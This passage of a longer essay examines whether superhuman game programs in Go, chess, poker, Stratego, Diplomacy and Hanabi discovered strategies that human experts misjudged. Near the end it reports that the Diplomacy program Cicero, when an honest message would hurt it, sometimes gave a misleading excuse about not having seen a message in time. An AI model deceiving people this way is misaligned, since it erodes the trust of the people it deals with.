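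Wu's description of modern engines suggests why. They are at their best in positions with many reasonable moves and no sharp tactics, where their moves are on average very slightly better than a professional's. A human may occasionally calculate a complicated fight better than an engine, but Wu says it is unheard of for a human to win by building up small advantages more skilfully. If AlphaGo beat Lee in this way, perhaps no single move explains the result. A reviewer could judge each of AlphaGo's moves reasonable and still not notice that Lee was falling behind.

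Some moves also looked bad because experts judged them by the wrong standard. DeepMind had built AlphaGo to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty. Late in the game, its move 167 seemed to give Lee a chance to fight back, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. An Younggil suggested that such a slack-looking move might be better understood as a declaration of victory. An expert who knows the program's goal can correct this kind of misjudgement without getting any better at Go.

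### Did AlphaGo need a deep search to find it?

Wu reports that a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a prior probability of about 25%, so a search would examine it almost at once. Today's networks therefore need little calculation to find the move.

According to Wu, there was little to calculate. The likely continuations are fairly obvious, and no tactical problem depends on them. It is hard to judge whether the resulting positions will turn out well over the next 50 to 100 moves, too far ahead for any person or program to work out. In 2016, professionals had no intuition that this kind of exchange could be good in such a position. For the argument from games, the move is much stronger evidence of better judgement than of considering more possibilities.

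Wu sees nothing in move 37 that is categorically different from what human experts do, since a top professional can also use a feeling for the particular position to find moves that strong amateurs would not consider. Wu also doubts that anyone could give a practical explanation in words of why the move works, because it depends on a general sense of which positions are preferable. An explanation like Kierulf's can therefore give reasons to consider the move seriously, but it cannot prove that the move was the best one. There may have been no single best move, since several others were about as good.

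KataGo's networks, like AlphaGo Zero's, learn from earlier searches, which may be why they favor the move before searching the position. We therefore can't infer from KataGo's prior how the 2016 program found the move. If the AlphaGo that played in Seoul still took its priors from a network that imitated people, and the 1 in 10,000 figure came from that network, the move started with a prior of about 0.0001.

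Such a low prior would not have been much of an obstacle. According to the British Go Association, Hassabis said that AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions per second. In the earlier worked example, a move with this prior needed about 39,000 simulations, which would take around four seconds at that speed. AlphaGo often spent more than a minute on a move. If the first evaluation had been unfavourable, as in the variant of that example, the search would have taken about 100 seconds to return to the move.

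So AlphaGo may have needed many simulations before it tried the move, but very few more to evaluate it as good. Or DeepMind may have changed the policy before the match, so that the search started with a higher prior for the move than the human figure. To decide between these explanations, we would need the record of AlphaGo's search at that moment, including the move's prior, its visits and its first few evaluations.

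### Move 78

Three days later, Lee won the fourth game with the help of an equally unexpected move. He had already lost the match, and he was using a strategy that had failed in the second game. He took territory around the edges and let AlphaGo build up a large area in the centre, which he planned to invade later. By move 77 the commentators had begun to think his position was hopeless. Lee then placed a white stone between two black ones, almost at the centre of the board. Gu Li, another top professional, called it a divine move and said he had not seen it coming.

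Google gives this move the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo made a mistake on its next move, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. At move 87 that estimate dropped sharply, and AlphaGo then played a series of very bad moves. It resigned after move 180, when its estimate was below 20%.

Redmond called move 78 brilliant on the day. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that after studying the move, he was convinced by the next day that it didn't work, although it had somehow prompted AlphaGo's fatal mistake. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016), a strong amateur wrote that two professionals commenting on the game had failed to find a way to make the move work against correct replies.

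The two famous moves are equally improbable by DeepMind's figure, but that figure doesn't measure a move's quality or its effect on the game. Move 37 was sound and made little difference to the result. Move 78 was probably unsound, but it turned a losing game into a winning one because the opponent answered it badly.

The low probability helps to explain why AlphaGo did not predict the move. Its search used the same policy to predict the opponent's replies as to pick its own candidates, so it would have run few simulations of a reply with such a low probability. But this can't explain the mistake at move 79, when the stone was already on the board and AlphaGo could devote its whole search to the resulting position. Its evaluations of the positions that followed may have been wrong, or the search may have neglected an important continuation several moves ahead. The Go writer David Ormerod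 suspected the latter, which is a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search.

DeepMind's team spent the next day looking for a bug. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), they found none, and team member Ioannis Antonoglou says the only "bug" was the quality of Lee's move. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, however, Silver said the team had known about this kind of failure before the match. In about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what they called a delusion, in which it misjudged something about the position for tens of moves, so Silver had predicted a 4–1 result.

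The fifth game showed how hard it was to tell from outside whether AlphaGo was having a delusion. At moves 58 and 59, AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its own stones die. In the official commentary, *Challenge Match*, Fan writes that the exchange was foolish if the aim was to find the best move, but that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed and it was by no means behind. The dead stones later proved useful. Silver recalls that the team was convinced AlphaGo was having another delusion, and realised only in the last few moves that it really was winning.

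Silver concludes that designers should trust a system once its judgement is better than their own. The two games only partly support this. In both, AlphaGo remained confident after a move that strong players considered a mistake, and in the fourth game the players were right. AlphaGo's better record made it the safer choice overall, but its confidence during a game did not show whether it was wrong in that game.

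## What else did machines discover in Go and chess?

Move 37 is a single move, remembered because it startled people. AlphaZero's chess provides a larger sample, since DeepMind had the program play more than a thousand games against the engine Stockfish and let a strong grandmaster study them. Computers have also solved some chess endgames completely, so people can check whether a move in them was good without relying on an engine's evaluation.

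### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In the first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. Silver and colleagues gave each program one minute per move. They ran Stockfish with 64 threads, or parallel calculations, and one gigabyte of memory to store positions it had already analysed.

As Doggers reported in *AlphaZero Chess*, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to these settings. Stockfish's programmers had worked hard to make it spend extra time at critical moments, and a fixed minute per move made that work useless. He also said the memory was far too small for so many threads and the version was a year old. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura also gave the result little credit, because he understood that AlphaZero had run on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like his laptop.

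DeepMind then held a second match under conditions much closer to those of a computer chess championship. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports 1,000 games with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores and, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018), had 32 gigabytes of memory and access to tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

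The critics were right that the first match had exaggerated AlphaZero's lead. In a later match, its score fell from 64% to 57%, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points instead of 100, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish, and it beat the original version with only a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. Stockfish won only when it had thirty times as much time as AlphaZero. When DeepMind gave Stockfish a book of prepared opening moves, it won a fair number of games with White but still lost the match. Some of AlphaZero's losses may be due to the randomness that DeepMind had added to its opening moves to avoid duplicate games.

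No match between the two could be completely fair, because Stockfish cannot use the specialised chips that AlphaZero runs on. Romstad called it a comparison of "apples to orangutans". The argument from games depends more on whether AlphaZero's unusual moves were sound. A dubious sacrifice might work against a handicapped opponent, but the second match makes that a less likely explanation of AlphaZero's success.

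### Giving up material

Chess players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and the queen as 9, and call the total a player's material. A sacrifice gives up material for some other advantage. Many sacrifices lead to checkmate or win the material back within a few moves, and an engine can confirm them by calculation. AlphaZero often gave up material with neither outcome in sight.

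In *Game Changer* (2019), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan sort AlphaZero's play into themes. One is keeping its own pieces mobile while restricting the opponent's, above all the king. Another is advancing the rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board in front of a rook.

Players name squares by column, from a to h, and by row, from 1 on White's side to 8 on Black's. Black's king often shelters on g8. As White, AlphaZero would push its pawn from h2 to h6, where it guards g7, closing one of the king's exits. The king is then stuck on the back row, and a white rook that gets there may give checkmate. Sadler told Pai (2019), in *Game Changer: Revitalizing the attack*, that giving up material hardly matters after that, because the advantage lasts. He had thought of restricting the king as something to do if the chance came up, whereas AlphaZero built whole games around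 it.

Keene (2019), in a *Spectator* column also titled *Game changer*, annotates a 2017 game in which AlphaZero, playing White, gave up a pawn on its eighth move. The game began 1 Nf3 Nf6 2 c4 b6 3 d4 e6 4 g3 Ba6 5 Qc2 c5.

| Moves | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 d5 exd5 7 cxd5 Bb7 | White pushes a pawn to d5, and each side captures a pawn there. Black's bishop and knight now attack the white pawn on d5, and nothing defends it. |
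| 8 Bg2 Nxd5 | White brings out a bishop instead of saving the pawn. Black's knight takes it, which puts Black a pawn ahead. |
| 9 0-0 Nc6 10 Rd1 Be7 11 Qf5 Nf6 | White moves its king to safety by castling, then attacks the knight with a rook and the queen. The knight retreats. |
| 12 e4 g6 13 Qf4 0-0 | White advances a second pawn in the centre. Black drives the queen back with a pawn and castles. |
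| 14 e5 Nh5 15 Qg4 Re8 | White's pawn attacks the knight again, and the knight goes to the edge of the board. |

By this point Black has used four of its fifteen moves on one knight, which has only one square left where White couldn't capture it immediately. Black's pawn move to g6 has also left two squares near its king, f6 and h6, that no black pawn can defend again. White's pieces can move freely while Black's get in one another's way, although White can't force checkmate or force a way to win back the pawn. AlphaZero went on to win.

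Keene marks Black's fifteenth move, which Stockfish chose, as the first new one in the game, so people had played this sacrifice before. He likens AlphaZero's style to Kasparov's, and Sadler also compares it to Mikhail Botvinnik's and Judit Polgar's. Sadler thinks people had lost confidence in this kind of attack over the previous twenty years because strong engines kept rating it as unsound. AlphaZero's games showed that human intuition about such positions had often been right.

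Stockfish misjudged these positions most clearly. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Doggers that in most of the games AlphaZero won, Stockfish evaluated its position as fine for about 20 moves before the position collapsed. Stockfish's much larger search did not make up for its poor estimates of these positions. This again supports the half of premise 2 about better judgement, though mainly by comparing two machines.

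The famous games are also a selection. Sadler picked twenty good ones for DeepMind to publish with its 2018 paper, while more than four fifths of the games in the main match were draws. The published wins are examples of what the style can achieve, but we can't learn from them how often a similar sacrifice led only to a draw.

### Human ideas that AlphaZero found again

AlphaZero learned without human games, so where its play agrees with human theory, as it often does, it independently supports that theory. Regan told Pai that some of its games followed current opening theory exactly. It tends to start with 1 d4 or 1 Nf3, and it answers 1 e4 with 1...e5, all ordinary moves. In shogi, Silver and colleagues found that it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other, from which it departed on the first move.

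In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence, citing the fact that AlphaZero found no secret shortcuts to victory and no counterintuitive openings. That is fair for the first few moves, but AlphaZero did find new plans within known openings. DeepMind made it play from a set position in the Schliemann, a sharp opening it does not choose by itself. It came up with a plan for Black, castling queenside and pushing the h-pawn, that Sadler says nobody had seen before.

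The overlap extends to the inside of AlphaZero's network. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the network represents concepts people use to think about chess, such as how freely the pieces can move or whether a player can capture the enemy queen. They calculated the value of each concept in positions from human games, then trained a probe for each concept to predict that value from the network's internal numbers. A probe is a very simple program, like the one Jenner and colleagues used on Leela, so if it succeeds, the network must contain the information in an easily readable form.

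Many of the probes succeeded. One predicted the overall score that Stockfish's evaluation formula gives a position, accounting for more than three quarters of the variation in that score. Many of the concepts began to appear around the same time, about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run. The network's value estimates depended mostly on material at first, and subtler factors such as king safety became important only later.

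As training went on, Stockfish's measure of material balance became harder to read from the later layers of AlphaZero's network. This fits Sadler's impression that AlphaZero puts less weight on material, and suggests that it stood out partly because of how it weighed familiar considerations.

But a difference between engines may not reflect a deep insight. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe differed most from Stockfish's score. In all twelve of those where the probe was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured, often midway through a queen exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore unfinished exchanges because another part of the program plays them out, while AlphaZero's network has to account for them itself.

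A probe can only find a concept that somebody thought to look for, and the network might actually be using something else that usually occurs with that concept. So these results don't rule out that AlphaZero also has concepts people lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports evidence that it does, and describes teaching some of them to four top grandmasters.

### Endgames with exact answers

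In all the cases so far, the evidence that a surprising move is good comes from another engine or the result of a game, and both can mislead. Endgame tablebases remove this problem because they list every position that a few given pieces can form, with the result of each under perfect play by both sides.

A computer builds a tablebase by working backwards from checkmate. To find White's wins, it proceeds as follows.

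1. List every possible position of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every position in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Mark every position in which White has a move that leads to a marked position.
4. Mark every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to marked positions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they add nothing new.

Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, and Black, with only a king on c8, is to move. The king can go only to b8, where White's queen gives checkmate on b7, or to d8, where it gives checkmate on d7. Step 3 marks both of the resulting positions, so step 4 marks this one. In the next round, step 3 marks as a win in at most two moves every position from which White could have reached this one. The computer finds Black's wins in the same way, and all the remaining positions are draws.

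This method doesn't need a policy, because it considers every move, or a value estimate, because every line ends in a known result. But the number of positions grows quickly. A king and queen against a king can form fewer than 40,000 positions with a given side to move, and each extra piece multiplies the number by up to about sixty. The seven-piece tablebases, complete since 2018, cover about 424 trillion positions, and work on all the eight-piece positions was still under way in 2026. Researchers can also use these exact results to check how often engines go wrong, as in *Road to Perfection* (2021).

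Tablebases have shown that some long-standing human judgments were wrong. In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up that was supposed to let a king and knight hold out against a king and two bishops. Players regarded the ending as a draw for more than a century. The tablebase shows that the bishops win in more than 90% of positions, although they can need 66 moves to capture the knight and 78 to give checkmate. A rook and bishop also beat two knights about 95% of the time, though experts had expected a draw.

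These are the clearest cases of expert misjudgement in the games, because the experts had plenty of time and the right answer is certain. Even with only five or six pieces on the board, they could not calculate far enough ahead. Anyone can now learn that two bishops beat a knight, but learning how to win that endgame is much harder.

The longest wins are harder still to follow. The record is 262 moves to checkmate with six pieces on the board and 549 with seven. In one eight-piece position that Marc Bourzutschky discovered in 2021, the winning side needs 584 moves just to reach a simpler winning endgame. Most of the moves in such a win make no visible progress. In one 200-move win, White has a pawn but does not move it until move 119. In another, of more than 500 moves, the white king visits all but 12 squares of the board. Chess writers have said that a grandmaster understands these moves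 no better than a beginner does. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes an eight-piece win that takes 273 moves to become clear. It is not very surprising that White is winning, with more material and a pawn near promotion, but the route is baffling.

Grandmasters have also had trouble with much smaller endgames. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes some who hurriedly tried to win with a queen against a rook in a tournament press room. They failed, amazed by the computer's perfect defence. The future grandmaster Peter Leko, then 14, was sure he could win this endgame but also failed. By breakfast the next day he had worked out the method in his head, and he then beat the computer without a mistake. Leko had needed only more time, but nobody has reported a similar breakthrough with the 549-move win.

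The record wins are extremes picked out from hundreds of trillions of positions. By contrast, winning with a queen against a bare king takes at most ten moves, and every chess player learns how to do it. The strangest wins also add little to a program's strength, because modern engines play endgames so well that tablebases improve their results only slightly. Sadler and Regan compared AlphaZero's evaluations with the tablebases and found the evaluations pretty good, although AlphaZero had worked everything out for itself. The long wins prove that there are winning plans experts neither foresee nor understand, but such plans are not the reason superhuman programs win.

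The tablebases' certainty also depends on the rules the computer used. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, so many of the long wins would be draws in a tournament. After tablebases revealed wins that needed more moves, the World Chess Federation extended the limit to 75 for some endgames in 1988, then returned to fifty for all endgames in 1992.

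Tablebases also leave out castling, since it is almost never possible with so few pieces left. Erik Pogosyants composed a puzzle in which White castles on the second move to give checkmate. A tablebase found a 33-move win that Pogosyants had missed, but it could not find his much quicker solution, because even a perfect search is limited to the moves in its model.

### A 300-year-old Go problem

Go has far too many positions for a complete table, so a program working on a hard problem has to rely on learned judgement. *Igo Hatsuyoron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. The problem starts in the middle of a fight, with Black to play, and the solver has to find the best result each side can achieve. Some early choices have effects a hundred moves later. People have worked on the problem for years and written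 books about it, and by 2019 their best solution had Black winning by 3 points.

Go engines were already superhuman by then, but they failed almost completely on this problem. KataGo's developer gives two reasons in a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street. The stones form such unusual shapes that the engines missed many of the key moves. The fights are also so finely balanced that one extra liberty, an empty point next to a group of stones, can decide them, so general knowledge of what usually works doesn't help. Even in ordinary games, these engines were known to be weak in large fights and unusual shapes, and people could sometimes outplay them there.

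The developer then trained KataGo on the problem for a week, starting from its strongest existing network. About 70% of the self-play games began from positions in the problem, and the rest were ordinary games that maintained its general strength. Most of the problem positions came from the middle of lines that people had studied or that KataGo itself had come to prefer. KataGo received no human judgments about which moves were best or who was winning. Before each game, the program adjusted the points that White receives for moving second until it rated the position as even, so a single point could decide who won.

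During the week, KataGo found most of the surprising moves that people had already discovered. It found one of the strangest, which players call the guzumi, only in the last few days. It also found apparent mistakes in some of the human analysis and three new moves in the main line. With these moves, it estimated that White would win by 1 or 2 points, whereas people had concluded that Black would win.

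KataGo's failure before this training matters as much to the argument as its discoveries afterward. It already had an exact model of Go and could search the problem for as long as anyone liked, but its judgement came from practice on ordinary games and did not carry over to a position unlike them. Human analysis also helped with the training by supplying many of the starting positions. The developer did not test whether KataGo would have found the key moves if it had started every game from the original position.

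KataGo's answer also lacks the certainty of a tablebase. In some lines its first estimate was badly wrong, and in others it needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on what seemed to be the right move. The professional Michael Redmond helped with a preliminary analysis, and early human study seemed to support the new moves. But the problem is so deep that further training or study could still reveal a move that changes the result again.

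## Does the pattern hold with hidden information and several players?

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, and one player's gain is always the other's loss. Few real-world dealings have both features. Poker, Stratego, Diplomacy and Hanabi each lack at least one, though all four are closed games. They show what happens to unfamiliar strategies when players must guess what others know and how they will react.

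### Why a move has no fixed value

If both players play perfectly from then on, a Go position is worth the same however they reached it, but the value of a poker bet depends on what the opponent thinks it means.

Suppose there is $100 in the pot and one last bet to make. Anna holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and Ben's middling hand beats only the worthless one. If Anna bets $100 only with the unbeatable hand, Ben can learn to fold every time, and she wins nothing beyond the pot. If she bluffs too often, he can profit by always calling. Ben risks $100 to win $200 when he calls, so calling and folding are equally good for him when a third of Anna's bets are bluffs. Anna's best plan with a worthless hand is therefore to bluff at random, with the probability that produces that proportion.

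A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains the advantage of playing an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses. If the game favours neither side, a player who follows such a strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and may win if the opponent makes mistakes.

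Finding such a strategy requires a different kind of search from AlphaZero's. Suppose one player in Rock-Paper-Scissors chooses first but keeps the choice secret. A program that looks one move ahead and assumes a random reply will value rock, paper and scissors equally, so it could play rock every time. An opponent who notices will always play paper. The values at the end of the search were wrong because they depended on how often the program plays each move, which the search ignored.

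### Poker

Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. It first used self-play to work out a rough strategy for the whole game. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much more or less each alternative would have won. It kept a running total of these differences, called regret, and chose actions with high regret more often in later hands. The self-play took eight days on a single server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

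During a real game, Pluribus searched for a better strategy for the current situation. To avoid the Rock-Paper-Scissors mistake, it assumed that beyond the end of its search each player might use the rough strategy or one of three variants, which folded more often, called more often or raised more often. Before acting on its actual cards, it also worked out how it would play every hand it could be holding, so that its bets would not give its cards away.

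Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in career winnings, took turns playing Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands. Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds (the forced bet that sets the stakes) per 100 hands, a very high rate against such opponents. Luck matters so much in poker that the standard error was 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands, but a player with no advantage would do this well only about 3% of the time.

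Pluribus differed most clearly from human professionals in how often it made "donk bets". A player makes a donk bet by opening a round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call. Professionals usually consider this a mistake, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, but Pluribus did it far more often than they do. Its play did come to match the advice of most experts against limping, which means entering a hand by just matching the big blind. Pluribus tried limping early in its training, then gradually stopped.

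Pluribus's overall success suggests that its donk bets were not costly, but doesn't show how much they earned. Part of its advantage came from using a familiar strategy better than people do. Darren Elias, one of the professionals who played against it, told Carnegie Mellon University that its major strength was mixing its choices, and that people try to do the same but cannot be perfectly random.

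Libratus, an earlier program by Brown and Sandholm, beat top professionals at two-player hold'em in 2017. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, Brown recalls that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Strong players had avoided such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players.

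Anna and Ben's example shows how an overbet can make sense. If Anna bets $1,000 instead of $100, Ben has to risk $1,000 to win $1,100, and he breaks even only when about 48% of her bets are bluffs. She can therefore bluff almost as often as she bets a winning hand, and profit from many more of her worthless hands. But if she bluffs too often or too rarely, the overbet is as bad as the professionals thought.

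A program's choices are harder to review in poker than in Go. Even with all the cards face up, an expert cannot tell whether a single overbet was good without knowing what the program would have done with other hands. Libratus beat the professionals even though, at the end of each day, they received a record of every hand it had held.

### Stratego

In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret and then try to capture the other's flag. A player learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights. A hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, while Stratego pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways. Pluribus's method of planning for every possible hand is therefore infeasible in Stratego.

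*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that uses informed guesses about its opponent's hidden pieces to choose moves. One network learns from self-play to choose moves and evaluate positions, and another learns to guess the hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of those pieces, simulates how each candidate move would play out under them, and shifts its choice somewhat towards the moves that did best.

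Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and more Dutch national titles than anyone else. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, which he knew would not adapt to him. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepMind spent $3 million to $4.5 million on training DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash had reached the top three on a large online Stratego site, but most of the best players had left that site by then. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

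Players noticed that Ataraxos often put its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and that it used some bluffs they thought far too risky. Some of its gambles seemed arrogant, and players felt it was "preternaturally lucky". Players also found it better than people at defending, punishing mistakes and converting good positions into wins, so its results did not depend only on its strange choices.

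The search helped only when it was kept close to the network's usual play. Ataraxos had an Elo rating of 2,095 without search and 2,218 with it. When the researchers removed that limit, the rating fell to 1,733. The search simulates opponents who play like Ataraxos, and without the limit it chose moves that worked only against them.

Self-play has also succeeded in Generals.io, a faster, real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program that beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. So when two players have opposed interests, programs have won with strategies that people avoid, even with hidden information.

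### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy will not lose applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a game in which several players each pick a point on a ring, trying to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player chooses a point from a different equilibrium, they will probably not be evenly spaced. Pluribus had no such guarantee in six-player poker but still won, perhaps because poker players have little to gain from cooperating.

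In Diplomacy, seven players control the armies and fleets of European powers and reveal their orders simultaneously. A player needs 18 of the map's 34 supply centres to win. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their orders.

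Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play alone. They began with a popular two-player version, France against Austria. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders per turn, and the good ones can be extremely rare. In one position, only two of Austria's options would dislodge a crucial French unit, and choosing at random would find one about once in a million tries. DORA looked for such options by taking a promising set of orders and changing those of a few neighbouring units.

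Top players of this version could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. DORA then won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% in another 13 as France, the harder side to play. Its strategy was still some way from an equilibrium, since a program trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of the time.

The researchers then used the same method to train DORA for the seven-player game. They tested it against SearchBot, which had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead. They also trained a third program that started from human games. It learned to evaluate positions through self-play but still took its candidate orders from a network that imitated people. In each test, one program played against six copies of another, so a program as strong as its opponents would get 14.3% of the score.

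| Single program | Six opponents | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |
| Program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA's two training runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Each had apparently settled on its own way of cooperating, so DORA's 11% probably doesn't just mean that it was weak. For example, if two allies want to capture a province, one has to attack while the other supports. Either ally can be the attacker, but if both attack, they block each other, and if both support, nobody moves. A player used to one arrangement will fail among players used to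 the other, however well it calculates.

DORA's strategy had some success against outsiders, scoring 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker program that imitated human play. But DORA was below average against stronger opponents with human habits, even though the same method had produced superhuman play with two players.

### Hanabi and private conventions

The same problem is easier to see in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in another player's hand. The third wrongly played card ends the game.

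Players can give a hint a second meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), "blue" might also mean "play your first card from the left". This is efficient if the partner uses the same code, as a copy of the same program always does.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 programs separately by self-play. The programs averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. In one such pair, the same hint meant "discard your first card" to one program and "play your second card" to the other.

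Hu and colleagues use a simpler game to explain the difficulty. You and a stranger each choose one of ten levers, and you score only if you choose the same one. Nine pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. The nine look alike, so picking one of them gives at best a one-in-nine chance of matching, worth about 0.11 points on average. The sensible choice is the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Self-play never settles on it, because two copies of a program that train together can learn to choose the same 1-point lever.

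Other-play randomly relabels the colours for each partner during training, so that a convention cannot depend on a particular colour. Programs trained this way still averaged 23.93 points with themselves, and their average with one another rose from 2.52 to 15.32, or to 22.07 with an additional training task. In a small preliminary test, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program.

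A stricter method trains a program to take earlier hints only literally. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, such programs scored 20.52 with copies of themselves and 20.41 with separately trained partners. Other-play programs scored higher with copies of themselves, at 23.98, but only 17.36 with separately trained partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a study with 241 people, found that programs based on the literal method received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. A program can therefore learn to be a good partner without human data if its training discourages private codes.

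People use codes too, and a program that reads hints literally will miss them. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) examined about 9,000 plays from two-player games on a Hanabi website. For each play, they calculated how likely the card was to fail given only the visible cards and the literal meaning of the hints. The cards failed 26 percentage points less often than calculated. The website's community publishes a system of conventions, so the gap is probably smaller among casual players.

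### Tying the search to human play

For Diplomacy, researchers dealt with the mismatch by building human behaviour into the search. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a search that does not simply maximise the expected score. It maximises

expected score − λ·D

where D measures how far the program's choice probabilities are from those of a network trained to imitate people. The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty for departing from human play.

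Suppose people choose one set of orders 50% of the time and another only 1% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the program will favour the rare orders only if their expected share of the total score is at least 39 percentage points higher. With λ at 0.0001, an advantage of 0.04 percentage points is enough.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used this idea in a program called Diplodocus. It predicts fairly human behaviour from the other players, using a mixture of values for λ so that some stay close to human habits and others depart from them more freely. After the first turn, it chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, which leaves it almost free to do something unusual.

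The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. The two versions averaged 27% and 26% of the score and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The standard errors were about four points, so the results don't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is fairly clear.

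Starting from human games was not enough to match Diplodocus. A program that began with human games and then trained freely by self-play scored 15% against a mixed group of programs, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for Diplodocus. It had drifted away from human play during training.

An unfamiliar strategy thus helps in a two-player zero-sum game, where an opponent's confusion can only be an advantage, but it can be a handicap when a player needs others to respond in a particular way. The "accurate enough model" of the world in the argument from games would have to include people's habits and expectations. DORA had the exact rules of Diplomacy, but the rules don't describe those habits. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play alone would not solve this problem even with infinite computing power, just as a program that talked only to itself would almost certainly not end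 up speaking English.

Once a program can predict people well, it can use unfamiliar strategies against them in these games too. Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped to develop another program, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus often used a fleet when playing Germany, which traditionally relies on armies. This left Germany's western border weak, but most people playing France thought a German fleet was no threat to them and did not attack. In another game, Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland, later recaptured it and finished in an extremely strong position. These are one expert's recollections of striking games, but they suggest that the German plan succeeded because of how people interpreted it, and it might have failed against opponents who noticed the weak border.

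Zijlstra worked on Cicero, which plays the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation in ordinary English. Its designers set it up to send messages that matched its plans, so it generally did not lie. When an honest message would have hurt its position, it sometimes sent nothing and later apologised for not seeing the other player's message in time. Players often accepted this excuse and kept cooperating, as long as Cicero did not use it on the same person too many times.

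## Can people learn what the machines found?

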